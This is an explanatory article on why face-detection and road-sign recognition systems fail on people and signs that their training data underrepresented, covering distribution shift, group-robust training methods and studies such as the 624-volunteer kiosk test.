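# Vision systems that fail on what their training data left out: face recognition at access points and road signs in other countries

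## How face recognition and road-sign recognition depend on their training images

Engineers build face recognition and traffic sign recognition systems with machine learning. They collect example images, label each with the right answer, and run a procedure that adjusts the software until its outputs match the labels. The software tends to work more reliably on people and signs that resemble the examples than on others. A Black courier in Oxfordshire lost access to the Uber Eats app after its selfie checks repeatedly failed to match his face, according to BBC News' *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*. A Tesla being tested in Belgium often displayed a speed limit of 50 km/h in 30 km/h zones, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026).

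Neither story alone proves anything about training images, because the fault could lie with a camera, a map or the person who checks the result. Finding the cause requires knowing what the software learned and which part of the system acted when.

### What a recogniser learns, and from what

The first fully automatic face recognition system, which Takeo Kanade built for a doctoral thesis about fifty years ago, located landmarks such as the corner of the mouth and compared their positions. Kanade chose in advance which features of a face to use, whereas modern developers train a neural network to learn them from data. A neural network is a long calculation whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. Most publicly available face recognisers have tens of millions of parameters, according to the Federation of American Scientists report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias,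 and the Limits of Technical Fixes*.

In its simplest form, the training uses pairs of images. If both show the same person, the procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the pair's similarity score; if they show two people, it lowers the score. After many of these adjustments, the network can turn any face image into a feature vector, a list of numbers, and the vectors for one person's photographs lie close together. The labels only identify the people and don't specify which facial features the network should use.

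People who arrive at an access point are almost never in the training set. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describe the trained network as a generic extractor of identity information from photos of strangers. This works as long as the newcomers differ from one another in the same ways as the people in the training set. If the training images included few faces of some kind, the network had few chances to learn how those faces differ.

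A sign recogniser learns from photographs of roads in which annotators have drawn a box around each sign and named its type. It can only answer with a type from a fixed list. Wu, Slieter and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Cross-Country Data Acquisition Strategy for ADAS via Street-View Imagery*, explain that naming signs is hard because many types differ only in a detail (such as the number on a speed-limit sign), some types have far more examples than others, and a sign fills very little of a high-resolution road photograph.

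Face and sign recognition systems learn what a face or a sign looks like only from their training images and labels. A driver who sees a yellow warning triangle for the first time, by contrast, may remember a driving lesson or guess the meaning from the sign's shape and the bend ahead. Engineers can add some variety to the training images, for instance by darkening copies to imitate dusk, but the copies still come from the same photographs. A model trained on a huge collection of web images and text has a wider range of examples to learn from, but it also depends on what its training data contains.

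Training also tends to end before the product reaches its users. Grother and colleagues note that operators do not usually adapt a face recognition system to their own local images. The training distribution, meaning the mix of people, objects and conditions the developer drew the images from, therefore still shapes the results at every site that uses the system.

### From the camera to the door

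At an access point, a camera first takes a picture of whoever stands in front of it. A face detector then searches the picture for a face and returns a bounding box, a rectangle around the face, without identifying the person. Many systems also check the image quality and check for impostors who hold up a photograph or wear a mask. Vendors order and name the steps differently, but the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* finds that most use a similar sequence.

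To match the face, the network then converts it into a feature vector, and the software computes a score for how similar this is to a stored vector. If the score is at or above the threshold, the software treats the two faces as the same person, and the door opens or the app unlocks. Otherwise, the person tries again or waits for a human to check.

The stored vector comes from an earlier photograph, such as a passport picture or a staff badge. In the courier's case, it came from a driver's profile photo, according to the law-firm bulletin BCLP's *UK HR Two-Minute Monthly* (2024). Comparing a face with one stored reference is called verification. Some gates don't require people to claim an identity and instead search a gallery of enrolled people, such as the passengers booked on a flight. This is called identification.

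Developers usually use training images for two parts of a face recognition system, the detector and the feature extractor. The two need different material, since a detector is trained on images with boxes around the faces and an extractor on images sorted by person. A group can therefore be plentiful in one set and scarce in the other. Engineers choose the lens, the lamp and the threshold, and these choices can also cause errors. Grother and colleagues give the example of a camera with too narrow a field of view, which crops the top of a tall person's head. The system could then reject that person at almost any later stage, and an investigator who saw only the rejection might well blame the matcher for a fault in the optics.

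### Error measures for faces

Two of the four measures concern the steps before matching. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), the international standard for such tests, defines a failure to acquire as a failure of capture and feature extraction to produce features suitable for comparison. In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) calculate the rate of such failures as the share of test subjects for whom the system took no image, or took one that did not pass its own quality check.

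Their failure-to-detect rate is instead the share of images for which the detector returns no valid box, meaning one that contains both eyes, the nose and the mouth. If a system depends on its detector, a failure to detect leads to a failure to acquire, but acquisition can also fail if the detector finds a face but the picture is too blurred to pass the quality check. Either failure first affects the person at the gate, whose identity somebody then has to check by hand. Cook and colleagues call this inconvenient and potentially prone to error.

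The other two measures concern matching. Suppose a tester makes N genuine comparisons, each between two images of one person, and M comparisons between images of different people. For a threshold T,

false non-match rate(T) = (genuine comparisons scoring below T) / N

false match rate(T) = (different-person comparisons scoring T or higher) / M

If 20 of 1,000 genuine comparisons score below T, the false non-match rate is 2%. A higher T lets in fewer impostors but turns away more legitimate users, and a threshold can eliminate both errors only if the two sets of scores don't overlap. Operators typically aim for a false match rate between one in a hundred and one in a million. According to Grother and colleagues, the vast majority of systems apply one fixed threshold to everybody. A group whose scores run higher or lower than other people's will have different error rates at the same gate.

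The legitimate user bears the burden of a false non-match. Grother and colleagues treat it as an inconvenience that a second attempt can usually fix. That is reasonable for a blink or a blurred photo, but less convincing when the cause persists from one photo to the next, as the courier's "continued mismatches" suggest it did. A false match lets an impostor in, which puts the owner of the building or account at risk. But when an operator uses the same technology to look for unwanted people, such as a casino searching a list of banned gamblers, a false match harms an innocent visitor.

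The false non-match rate excludes people whose faces the system failed to capture in a usable image. For example, if a gate failed to capture 5 of every 100 legitimate users and wrongly rejected 2% of the other 95, about 7 in 100 would fail on the first try, even though the false non-match rate would be 2%. ISO/IEC therefore define a separate false reject rate, which counts whole verification transactions.

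### From the road sign to the speed display

Road-sign recognition in a car begins in much the same way. A detector finds the sign in the camera image and draws a box around it, then a recogniser identifies its type. Intelligent speed assistance, among other functions, uses the result to show the driver the current speed limit, and may also warn about the limit or help the driver keep to it.

Recognising a sign is not enough to determine the speed limit, however, because the sign may apply only to the exit lane or to lorries, or may have stopped applying at the last junction. Cars therefore often combine the camera's reading with a map of stored limits and with rules about where limits begin and end. Some limits depend on rules that are not posted nearby. Brussels-Capital Region's *Brussels, City 30* gives 30 km/h as the general rule in Brussels, with 50 or 70 on certain major roads and 20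 in residential zones. Even if a camera read every sign correctly, the car would still need that rule for the stretches between signs. Maps also go out of date, so designers have to decide which source takes priority when the map and the camera disagree.

A number appears on the display or reaches the speed control only after these steps. An error can arise at any of them, so the car can miss the sign, misname it, or read it correctly and still arrive at the wrong limit. The error in the Belgian test seems to have been of the last kind, since the Tesla's screen showed that the system had recognised the 30 km/h signs. According to RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority that approved Tesla's system, the driver remains legally responsible and must stay in control. Pedestrians and cyclists share the physical risk with the people in the car.

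### Distribution shift and its kinds

Write x for an image and y for the right answer to it. P(x) is the probability of meeting that image, and P(y|x) is the probability that y is the right answer given the image. Multiplied together they describe the whole situation:

P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y|x)

Distribution shift is any difference between this distribution in the training data and the same distribution in use. It can sit in the first factor, in the second, or in both. (For a face matcher, x is a pair of images and y is either "same person" or "different people".)

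Poland's warning signs have a yellow background, while Germany's have a white one. A recogniser trained on German roads therefore receives images in Poland that were rare or absent in its training. This is covariate shift, because P(x) has changed but the right answer for any given image has not. A yellow triangle warning of a bend means the same as a white one. Wu and colleagues mention a subtler case in Sweden, where the sign for a general danger has a vertical line instead of an exclamation mark.

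The rarity of darker skin in a face data set is an example of subpopulation shift, in which the shares of groups change but the images within each group look as they did before. P(x) is a mixture of groups, P(x) = Σ w(g) · P(x|g), where w(g) is the share of group g. Suppose, with invented figures, that a detector misses 1% of lighter-skinned faces and 20% of darker-skinned ones, and that darker-skinned people make up 2% of the training images. It then misses about 1.4% of faces in a crowd with that mix. At a site where darker-skinned people make up half of the visitors, the same detector misses 10.5%. If the training images included no darker-skinned people, the developer could not estimate the group's miss rate from its own data.

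A red ring around a black "50" means 50 miles per hour in Britain, about 80 km/h, and 50 km/h in France. The same image has a different correct answer in each country, so P(y|x) changes, which is called concept shift. Extra photographs of the sign cannot resolve this, because the sign does not show the unit. If the task is only to name the sign, "limit, 50" is correct in both countries, and the ambiguity arises when the system converts that name into a speed. Adding the car's location as an input removes the ambiguity. Face matching hardly has this problem, since whether two photographs show the same person does not depend on the country.

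If a recogniser's list of sign types has no entry for a bus-lane sign that gives hours of operation, that sign is an unseen class. The recogniser can assign it to the nearest type on the list or treat it as background, and both are wrong. A detector that learned only to separate signs from everything else may still draw a box around it, so the system can locate a sign that it cannot classify. A stranger's face is not an unseen class in this sense, because a face matcher scores pairs of images and needs no entry for each person.

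A car that crosses one border may run into all of these on the same afternoon.

### Knowing what a training set left out

People who report a failure often add that the group or the sign was missing from the training data, but outsiders can seldom check this. Academic developers generally name their data sets, and one common choice, MS-Celeb-1M, holds ten million images of about 100,000 people. Commercial vendors generally do not give details, according to FAS. Even the owner of a data set may not know its make-up well, because it is hard to audit so many images scraped from the web.

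Researchers therefore have to infer what the training data contained. Grother and colleagues used a developer's location as a stand-in for the faces in its training data, and they state that they did not analyse cause and effect. For one of the two systems that Cook and colleagues tested, the maker had disclosed neither the face detector nor the images used to train it. They also offer an explanation that does not start from training data: skin lightness may matter because of how it interacts with the camera's optics.

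Researchers who train a system themselves know where its training images came from. Wu and colleagues, for example, trained their sign detector on German driving images before adapting it to Poland, Sweden and France. Someone who tests a production car from the outside usually has to infer the source of the images from how the car behaves.

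## Why training neglects rare groups and cannot learn absent ones

A training procedure adjusts a network's parameters to lower a single number. For each training image it computes a loss, which is close to zero if the network gave the right label with high confidence and grows as the answer gets worse. It then averages the losses over all n images:

average loss = (1/n) · Σ loss(i)

Researchers call this standard approach empirical risk minimisation, or less formally plain training. The average does not mention groups of people or types of sign, but anyone can sort the images into groups and add up the same losses group by group. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, write the result as a weighted sum. If w(g) is group g's share of the training images and L(g) is the average loss on that group, then

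average loss = Σ w(g) · L(g)

Training weights each group by its share of the data, and that share may reflect only how the data was collected. In the medical records that *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) deals with, the share depends on which tests doctors happened to order.

In an invented example, group A supplies 95% of the images and group B 5%, and error rates stand in for losses. Model 1 errs on 1% of A and 20% of B, so its average error is 0.95 · 1% + 0.05 · 20% = 1.95%. Model 2 errs on 2% of A and 5% of B, which averages 2.15%. Plain training therefore favours Model 1, although it fails members of B four times as often as Model 2 does. If B's share rose above 6.25%, training would favour Model 2, because its 15-point advantage on B would then outweigh its 1-point disadvantage on A.

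If B's share is zero, the term for B disappears from the sum. Model 1 then scores 1%, even if it fails on every member of B. Some of what a network learns from A may also hold for B, so training might reduce errors on B by accident, but the objective does not depend on those errors.

Having a small share of the training data does not always harm a group's results. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) reports that a group's share is crucial in some cases and makes no difference in others. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) finds that some imbalanced training sets also give robust results. A developer therefore has to measure a group's error rate rather than infer it from the group's share.

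### Why the usual test set hides the gap

Developers usually set aside a random part of the collected images for testing and train on the rest, so the test set has roughly the same mix of groups as the whole collection. In the example, a test set of 10,000 images would contain about 9,500 from A and 500 from B. Model 1 would make 95 errors on A and 100 on B, and the developer would report an accuracy of 98.05%. More than half of the errors fall on the 5% of images from B, but nobody can see this unless somebody has labelled the test images by group and sorted them. If the collection has no images from B, neither does the test set, and sorting it cannot reveal errors on B.

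A classifier can have high average accuracy and still get most of one group wrong. In *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025), a chest X-ray classifier was right on 90.8% of images overall but on only 22.0% of those in its worst group.

### Underspecification: equal scores, different behaviour

If the training data contain no examples of B, they give no reason to prefer a model that errs on 5% of B over one that errs on 60%, provided both do equally well on A. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that score about equally well on held-out data from the same source. Which of these models the developer gets may depend on seemingly unimportant choices, such as the random seed, a number that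 determines the network's random starting values.

Researchers trained the same standard image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 networks performed almost identically on ordinary test photographs, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Scores on the ordinary photographs were almost no help in predicting which networks would do better on the pixelated ones.

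D'Amour and colleagues repeated the exercise with medical systems meant for real use. Ten copies of a detector for diabetic eye disease differed more on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data than on the standard test set. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier also varied in their accuracy on particular skin types, but this evidence is weaker. For one medium-to-dark skin type, the variation was larger than chance would easily explain (p = 0.03), while for the others it could be sampling noise, and they call the result exploratory. If it holds, a developer could retrain a system on the same images and get a different accuracy gap between groups.

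### Shortcut features

In an underspecified problem, a good model and a bad one fit the training data equally well, but training data can also favour the bad one. To study this, Shiori Sagawa and three colleagues built a data set called Waterbirds, described in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They placed birds from photographs on new backgrounds, usually water for waterbirds and land for landbirds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

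A network can do well on these images by looking at the background, a shortcut feature that goes along with the right answer in the training data but has no necessary connection to it. Relying on the background adds little to the training loss, since the 56 waterbird images that contradict it are about 1.2% of the terms in the sum. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, and it reached 97.3% accuracy on average but 60.0% on its worst group.

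Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks are symptoms of one problem, shortcut learning. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) list cases that other researchers found by examining which parts of an image a network relied on. One network recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photograph, and a pneumonia detector relied on markers specific to each hospital. Delzer and Bender add that test images often contain the same shortcut as the training images, so a network that relies on it can still score well.

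Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, measured how much such a test can overstate accuracy. They trained a network to detect fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays selected so that the presence or absence of a pacemaker matched the diagnosis in 87.5% of cases. The network was 89.8% accurate on validation images with the same pattern, but 65.9% accurate on images where pacemakers were unrelated to the diagnosis.

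A sign recogniser trained only in Germany could likewise learn to treat a white background as part of what makes a warning sign, and no German image would contradict this. Training on far more images doesn't reliably prevent the problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested vision-language models, which learn from images together with text, on pictures chosen to expose shortcuts, and the best model at the time scored 37.9%.

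### Changing the objective

If the trouble comes from the weights in the sum, an obvious remedy is to change them. In reweighting, the engineer replaces the shares w(g) with other weights, most simply equal ones. With k groups the training procedure then minimises

Σ (1/k) · L(g)

Engineers multiply the loss on each image by a factor that is larger for rare groups, or draw images from every group equally often.

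Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) goes further and drops the average. It minimises the loss of whichever group currently does worst:

minimise over all parameter settings: max over g of L(g)

The version Sagawa and colleagues introduced keeps a weight for every group. At each step it takes a training example, raises the weight of that example's group by an amount that grows with the loss, and rescales all the weights so that they add up to one. It then adjusts the network's parameters, by more when the group's weight is high. Groups with high losses therefore gain influence over training until their losses fall into line with those of the other groups. The method adds less than 5% to computing time.

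Applied to the example, both methods prefer Model 2. They part ways if a third model is available that errs on 4.5% of each group:

| | Error on A | Error on B | Average at 95:5 | Equal-weight average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1% | 20% | **1.95%** | 10.5% | 20% |
| Model 2 | 2% | 5% | 2.15% | **3.5%** | 5% |
| Model 3 | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 4.5% | **4.5%** |

Plain training picks Model 1, equal reweighting picks Model 2, and group DRO picks Model 3. Model 3 makes more than twice as many errors on A as Model 2 and is half a point better on B. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much an error harms the person it affects.

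What group DRO offers in return is protection against subpopulation shift. An average can never exceed its largest term, so Model 3's error rate stays at 4.5% whatever mix of A and B turns up at a site. Model 1's could be anywhere between 1% and 20%. (This assumes that error rates within each group stay the same in use as they were when the developer measured them, which a new camera could easily upset.)

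### The original experiments

At first, group DRO did no better than plain training. With ordinary settings, both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to tell blond hair from dark. Sagawa and colleagues traced this to the size of modern networks. Theirs could fit practically every training image, including the rare ones, so the training loss was near zero for every group and no objective could reduce it much further. The network had in effect memorised the rare images without learning anything that carried over to new ones.

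The worked example assumes that a model must trade errors on A against errors on B, but a large network may face no such trade-off during training and still fail on B afterwards.

The remedy was to combine group DRO with regularisation, which keeps the network from fitting the training images perfectly. Regularisation methods include penalising large parameter values and ending training early. On Waterbirds, a strong penalty on large parameter values cut plain training's accuracy on the worst group to 21.3%, because the network had to make some errors and minimising average loss concentrated them on the rare images. Group DRO with the same penalty reached 84.6%.

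Sagawa and colleagues then tuned plain training, reweighting and group DRO over the same range of penalties and stopping points. The accuracies on the worst group were:

| Data set | Smallest group in training | Plain training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56 of 4,795 | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity portraits, hair colour | 1,387 of 162,770 | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
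| Sentence pairs, agree or contradict | 1,521 of 206,175 | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Group DRO lowered average accuracy by between 1.4 and 3.5 points. On the sentence pairs, reweighting did worse than plain training, apparently because it overemphasised one rare group to the detriment of the others.

Regularisation is still needed in models newer than the 2019 networks. *STaR-DRO* (2026) applies a newer variant to a language model with about three billion parameters and again gets its best results with strong regularisation, which narrowed the range of losses across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

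### Do these methods beat well-tuned plain training?

Later comparisons have been less favourable. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) compared plain training with about a dozen methods for reducing gaps between groups on seven image data sets, tuning every method separately on each. Most of the specialised methods did not reliably beat plain training. Group DRO scored slightly lower than plain training on the worst group in five of the seven sets. Random data augmentation, which alters the training images without regard to group, gave the most dependable improvement. It never lowered the worst group's score, but it raised it by less than two points at best.

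This result differs from the gains of 2019 partly because the two studies define the groups differently. Tan and colleagues measure accuracy on Waterbirds by background alone, so waterbirds on land are averaged with the landbirds there, which dilutes any improvement on the hard cases. Gains are still large under the older definition. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) cites published worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 72.6% for plain training and 91.4% for group DRO.

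But Tan and colleagues also suspect that Waterbirds is too easy. Many methods improved both accuracy and fairness on it, but few did so on data sets of real people grouped by sex, age or skin type. The background in Waterbirds is a single, obvious shortcut that researchers added on purpose. The reasons a system does worse on some people are usually subtler, and several may act at once. The evidence supports using group DRO when the shortcut is known and labelled, but shows little advantage over careful tuning for reducing gaps between groups of people in general.

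Last-layer retraining relies on the same information but takes less computation. Engineers train a network in the usual way, freeze everything except its final layer, and train that layer again on a small held-out set. The idea is that the network has already learned to detect the bird as well as the background, but gives the background too much weight in the final layer. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that the benefit comes mainly from a better balance of groups in the held-out set. When that set had the same imbalance as the training data, retraining gave no improvement.

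### What the methods need

Group DRO and equal reweighting require a group label on every training image. Last-layer retraining in its standard form needs group labels only on the held-out set. Some other methods are presented as needing none, because they give extra weight to images the network gets wrong, but Gourabathina and colleagues point out that several of these still use group labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training.

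The labels must also capture the cause of the failure. Alloula and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model that worked better for one sex, and balancing the training data by sex did not help. Other researchers later found that the model was using chest drains and wires as shortcuts, and that these appeared at different rates in men's and women's X-rays. The gap closed once the test images were balanced for drains and wires. In Alloula and colleagues' own experiments, grouping the images by the shortcut and the diagnosis together improved the results of group DRO and reweighting. Grouping them by the attribute that showed the disparity usually gave worse results than plain training. Similarly, a disparity in face recognition may appear between skin tones but may be caused partly by the camera.

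A few rare images aren't enough either. Delzer and Bender tested several correction methods with very little data and found that the validation set, the images used to choose settings, had too few rare examples to make that choice reliable. They note that earlier studies often validated on sets with many rare examples, which makes the methods look more practical than they are.

Group DRO has no direct control over a group that is present in the training data but not labelled as a group. Gourabathina and colleagues prove that when a group is left out of the objective, group DRO can gain nothing over plain training or can produce a model that treats the omitted group worse. They note that this need not happen to every omitted group.

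A group that is absent from the training data is harder to handle because it has no images to label. Reweighting multiplies the losses on B's images by a factor, but without images there are no losses to multiply, so even a large factor has no effect. Group DRO takes the maximum loss over the groups in the training data, which excludes L(B). Its guarantee covers any new mixture of those groups, but not a site full of people from B.

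Researchers in domain generalisation have tried to do without examples from the place of use. They train on several sources, such as photographs from several countries, and look for methods that carry over to an unseen source. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) recalls an influential earlier finding that carefully tuned plain training matched or beat the prominent methods, and *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites several studies that agree. However, it also proves that under concept shift, as with the "50" signs, a model that receives information about the source can do better than one trained on pooled data from all the sources.

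For the rest, a developer has to add information that the training images lack. An engineer who knows that Polish warning signs are yellow can recolour the German ones before training, but that knowledge has to come from somewhere other than the German photographs.

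## Face detection: when the system does not find a face

When a detector finds no face, matching never starts, and the person at the gate gets a message such as "face not found". Older and newer detectors search for faces in different ways, which affects who gets that message.

### How a Haar cascade searches a picture

In 2001 Paul Viola and Michael Jones published a face detector fast enough for live video on an ordinary computer. Programmers call it a Haar cascade, after the mathematician Alfréd Haar, whose step-shaped functions resemble the light and dark rectangles it uses. OpenCV, a free image-processing library, includes a pre-trained version.

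The software uses only brightness, so it first converts the picture to greyscale. It then moves a small square window across the picture, repeats this with larger windows, and classifies each window as containing a face or not. One photograph can yield many thousands of windows.

To decide, it lays adjoining rectangles over the window and compares how bright they are:

feature value = (total brightness in one rectangle) − (total brightness in its neighbour)

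One useful feature compares a rectangle across the eyes with another across the upper cheeks, because the eye region is usually darker. Another compares the bridge of the nose with the eyes on either side. The software prepares a table of running totals in advance so that it can get the total for a rectangle of any size with four look-ups.

A single comparison is weak evidence of a face, since many walls and shirts also have a dark band above a light one. During training, an algorithm tests a huge number of possible rectangles on example windows with and without faces. It keeps the most informative ones and groups them into stages, each of which combines its features by weighted vote. The original detector had 38 stages and about 6,000 features in all, but its first stage had only two. Windows that passed the first stage went on to stages with more features. The method is fast because it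 rejects most windows early.

The price is that a window has to pass every stage. If each of 38 stages independently kept 99.9% of the faces it received, about 96% of faces would get through. At 99% per stage, only 68% would. (The detector tries several overlapping windows on each face, so a real face gets more than one chance.)

### Why poor exposure hurts

In an invented example on a brightness scale from 0 to 255, a face's cheeks average 180 and its eye region 120, a difference of 60. In a badly lit picture of a darker face, the averages might be 45 and 33, a difference of 12. The software partly corrects for this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation of brightness in the window, a measure of how much the brightness varies there. If the standard deviation is 40 in the first picture and 8 in the second, both results are 1.5, and the dim face passes as easily as the bright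 one.

The correction fails when something else in the window is bright. A sunlit pane behind the person's ear could raise the standard deviation in the second picture from 8 to 40. The result would then be 0.3, which may be too low to count as a face. The correction also cannot restore detail that the camera never recorded. A camera that sets its exposure for a bright hall may leave a dark-skinned face with few distinct shades, and random sensor noise can then obscure the differences between them. Glasses and hats interfere with detection by covering or shading the regions that the rectangles compare.

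A neural detector learns its own image features, which can combine edges, textures and shapes over several layers. One common type, the single shot detector, starts from a fixed set of boxes in many sizes and proportions. In one pass, it calculates how likely each box is to contain a face and how to shift the box's edges to fit better. It does this for every box, rather than rejecting some after only two brightness comparisons.

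Light and skin tone still affect neural detectors. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three commercial detectors, from Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and three academic ones. They made 75 degraded copies of each of 66,662 photographs, adding effects such as blur, noise and snow, and measured how much each detector's output changed. The output generally changed more for people who were older, darker-skinned, masculine-presenting or dimly lit, and the commercial detectors did not generally have smaller disparities than the academic ones. The researchers treated each detector's output on the clean photograph as correct, so the test measures stability rather than accuracy, and a face missed in both the clean and degraded versions would not count as an error.

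### Two kiosks and 624 volunteers

Cook and colleagues tested two kiosks that photograph travellers so that a face recognition system can identify them. Both were already in limited use, and the test assessed whether they were ready for wider deployment. Each of the 624 volunteers used System A and then System B. System B detected faces with OpenCV's Haar cascades, one for the face and one for the eyes.

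The volunteers reported their own age, sex, height and race, but the researchers measured skin lightness with a calibrated colour meter on both temples. Two reviewers noted from the images who wore glasses or had something on their head.

System A failed to acquire a usable image of 2 people (0.32%), and System B failed for 44 (7.05%). System A had already captured 43 of those 44. System B failed on 17.7% of the volunteers in the darkest skin band and on nobody in one of the lighter bands. It failed on 24% of people with head coverings, compared with 4.6% of those without, and on 15.4% of people with glasses, compared with 3.3% of those without.

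These factors overlap, for instance because older people more often wear glasses. Cook and colleagues therefore fitted a logistic model, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. If p is the probability that System B fails to acquire a person, their fitted equation is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −4.23 − 0.63 · lightness + 1.90 · head covering + 1.92 · glasses + 0.52 · age

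Lightness and age are measured in standard deviations above the average, while glasses and head covering are 1 for yes and 0 for no. For someone of average age and skin lightness with a bare head and no glasses, p is 1.4%. Glasses raise it to 9.0%, and a head covering raises it to 8.9%. It rises from 0.45% for the lightest skin in the sample to 8.03% for the darkest, and from 0.5% for the youngest volunteer to 4.4% for the oldest. The model excludes race, sex and height because they added too little once the other factors were included.

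Cook and colleagues suspected the detector, so they ran three freely available ones on the photographs that System A had taken. They also ran them on enrolment photographs of the same people, taken beforehand to the standard of an identity document. One detector was OpenCV's Haar cascade. Another came from Dlib, a similar library, and relies on the directions of edges in small patches of the image. The last was a neural single shot detector whose files date from 2018 or earlier. They failed to find a face in the following shares of the photographs:

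| Photographs | OpenCV Haar cascade | Dlib | Neural detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A, 622 images | 8.36% | 4.02% | 0% |
| Enrolment, 624 images | 0.32% | 0% | 0% |

In the study's best-known result (top left cell), the Haar cascade's estimated failure rate on System A's photographs rose from 0.28% for the lightest skin to 24.34% for the darkest. These figures come from rerunning the software, and the gap at the live kiosk was smaller. The 24.34% has a standard error of 8 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 40%, and even 10% would be a serious problem at an airport.

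Glasses and head coverings also mattered in the rerun. Glasses raised the estimated failure rate from 1.8% to 11.9%, and head coverings raised it to 7.3%. Age did not matter, which suggests that System B's trouble with older people may have come from another part of the kiosk. Dlib's detector had a smaller skin-tone gap, from 0.3% to 5.9%, but failed far more often on tall people. Its estimated failure rate rose from practically zero for the shortest volunteer to 22.8% for the tallest, with an even larger standard error.

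The gap disappeared on the enrolment photographs because there were almost no failures to compare. In these photographs, the volunteers faced the camera in front of a grey background, with a neutral expression and no glasses or head coverings. Several conditions changed at once, so it is unclear from the comparison which of them helped.

The neural detector found a face in every System A photograph, so the dark faces in them were recorded well enough to detect. The Haar cascade found nearly all of the same faces in the enrolment photographs, so it can detect dark skin under good conditions. The failures came from using an old detector on pictures taken quickly and with less control.

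### Three kinds of test, and why two could miss this

International standards for biometrics distinguish technology, scenario and operational tests. A technology test runs one component on a fixed collection of images, so it is easy to repeat and good for comparing products. The rerun on the enrolment photographs was in effect a technology test, and a developer who stopped there would have found the Haar cascade's failure rate of 0.32% acceptable. Cook and colleagues add that a mostly light-skinned test population could also have kept the overall failure rate low.

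An operational test measures an installed system on its real users, so its conditions are realistic. But the light and the crowd change from hour to hour, and privacy rules usually limit what the operator may record about people. An operator who counted failures at one of System B's existing sites would probably not have known the skin tone of the people the system failed on.

The kiosk trial was a scenario test, in which new volunteers use the complete system in a controlled copy of its intended setting. The researchers could measure each person's skin, film them using the system and look for the cause of any failure. Such a test needs a building, staff and several hundred people, and its results apply to the real setting only to the extent that the copy resembles it.

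The US Department of Homeland Security, which paid for the kiosk study, found a similar fault in a prototype for airport security. According to Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems*, the prototype matched faces well, but its face detector, which ran first, was right only 88% to 97% of the time, depending on skin tone, race, gender and age. The Transportation Security Administration added a manual photo step that takes two or three seconds. Nextgov/FCW's *TSA’s facial recognition tech is highly accurate, review says* (2025) reported that in a scenario test of the agency's regular checkpoint system with more than 1,600 volunteers, face capture worked over 99% of the time, without significant differences between groups. A large gap in detection is therefore avoidable, at least when a cooperative traveller stands in front of a well-placed camera.

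### What the kiosk study leaves open about training data

Biometric Update's *Facial recognition systems based on older methods show high levels of bias* says the older detectors "appear to have been trained primarily on lighter-skinned individuals". This is the reporter's inference and may well be true, but Cook and colleagues did not examine what any of the three detectors were trained on. The detectors differ in design as well as in training images, and a Haar cascade would still rely only on differences in brightness even if it were trained on a balanced set of faces. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to train the same design on different mixes of faces.

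John Howard, one of the study's researchers, asked developers on LinkedIn not to use OpenCV in public-facing applications that deal with faces. The problem is OpenCV's old cascade detector, not the whole library, since the neural detector that found every face also ran in OpenCV. The library's Python package is downloaded more than half a million times a day, and the cascade is common in beginners' tutorials. Cook and colleagues suggest that OpenCV's maintainers retire such methods where a better one is as easy to use.

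### The UK passport photo checker

People who apply for a British passport online upload a photograph, and software warns them if it seems to break the rules on, for example, expression or lighting. The Home Office introduced this checker in 2016. In 2019, New Scientist obtained documents in which the department acknowledged that people "with very light or very dark skin" had difficulty providing an acceptable photograph in its user research, but said that "the overall performance was judged sufficient to deploy" (quoted in the BBC's *Passport facial recognition checks fail to work with dark skin*).

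The software mistook Joshua Bada's lips for an open mouth. Cat Hallam, a technology officer at Keele University, got a message that her eyes were closed and her mouth was open, according to Adams in *Home Office Knew Passport Facial Recognition Failed With Dark Skin*.

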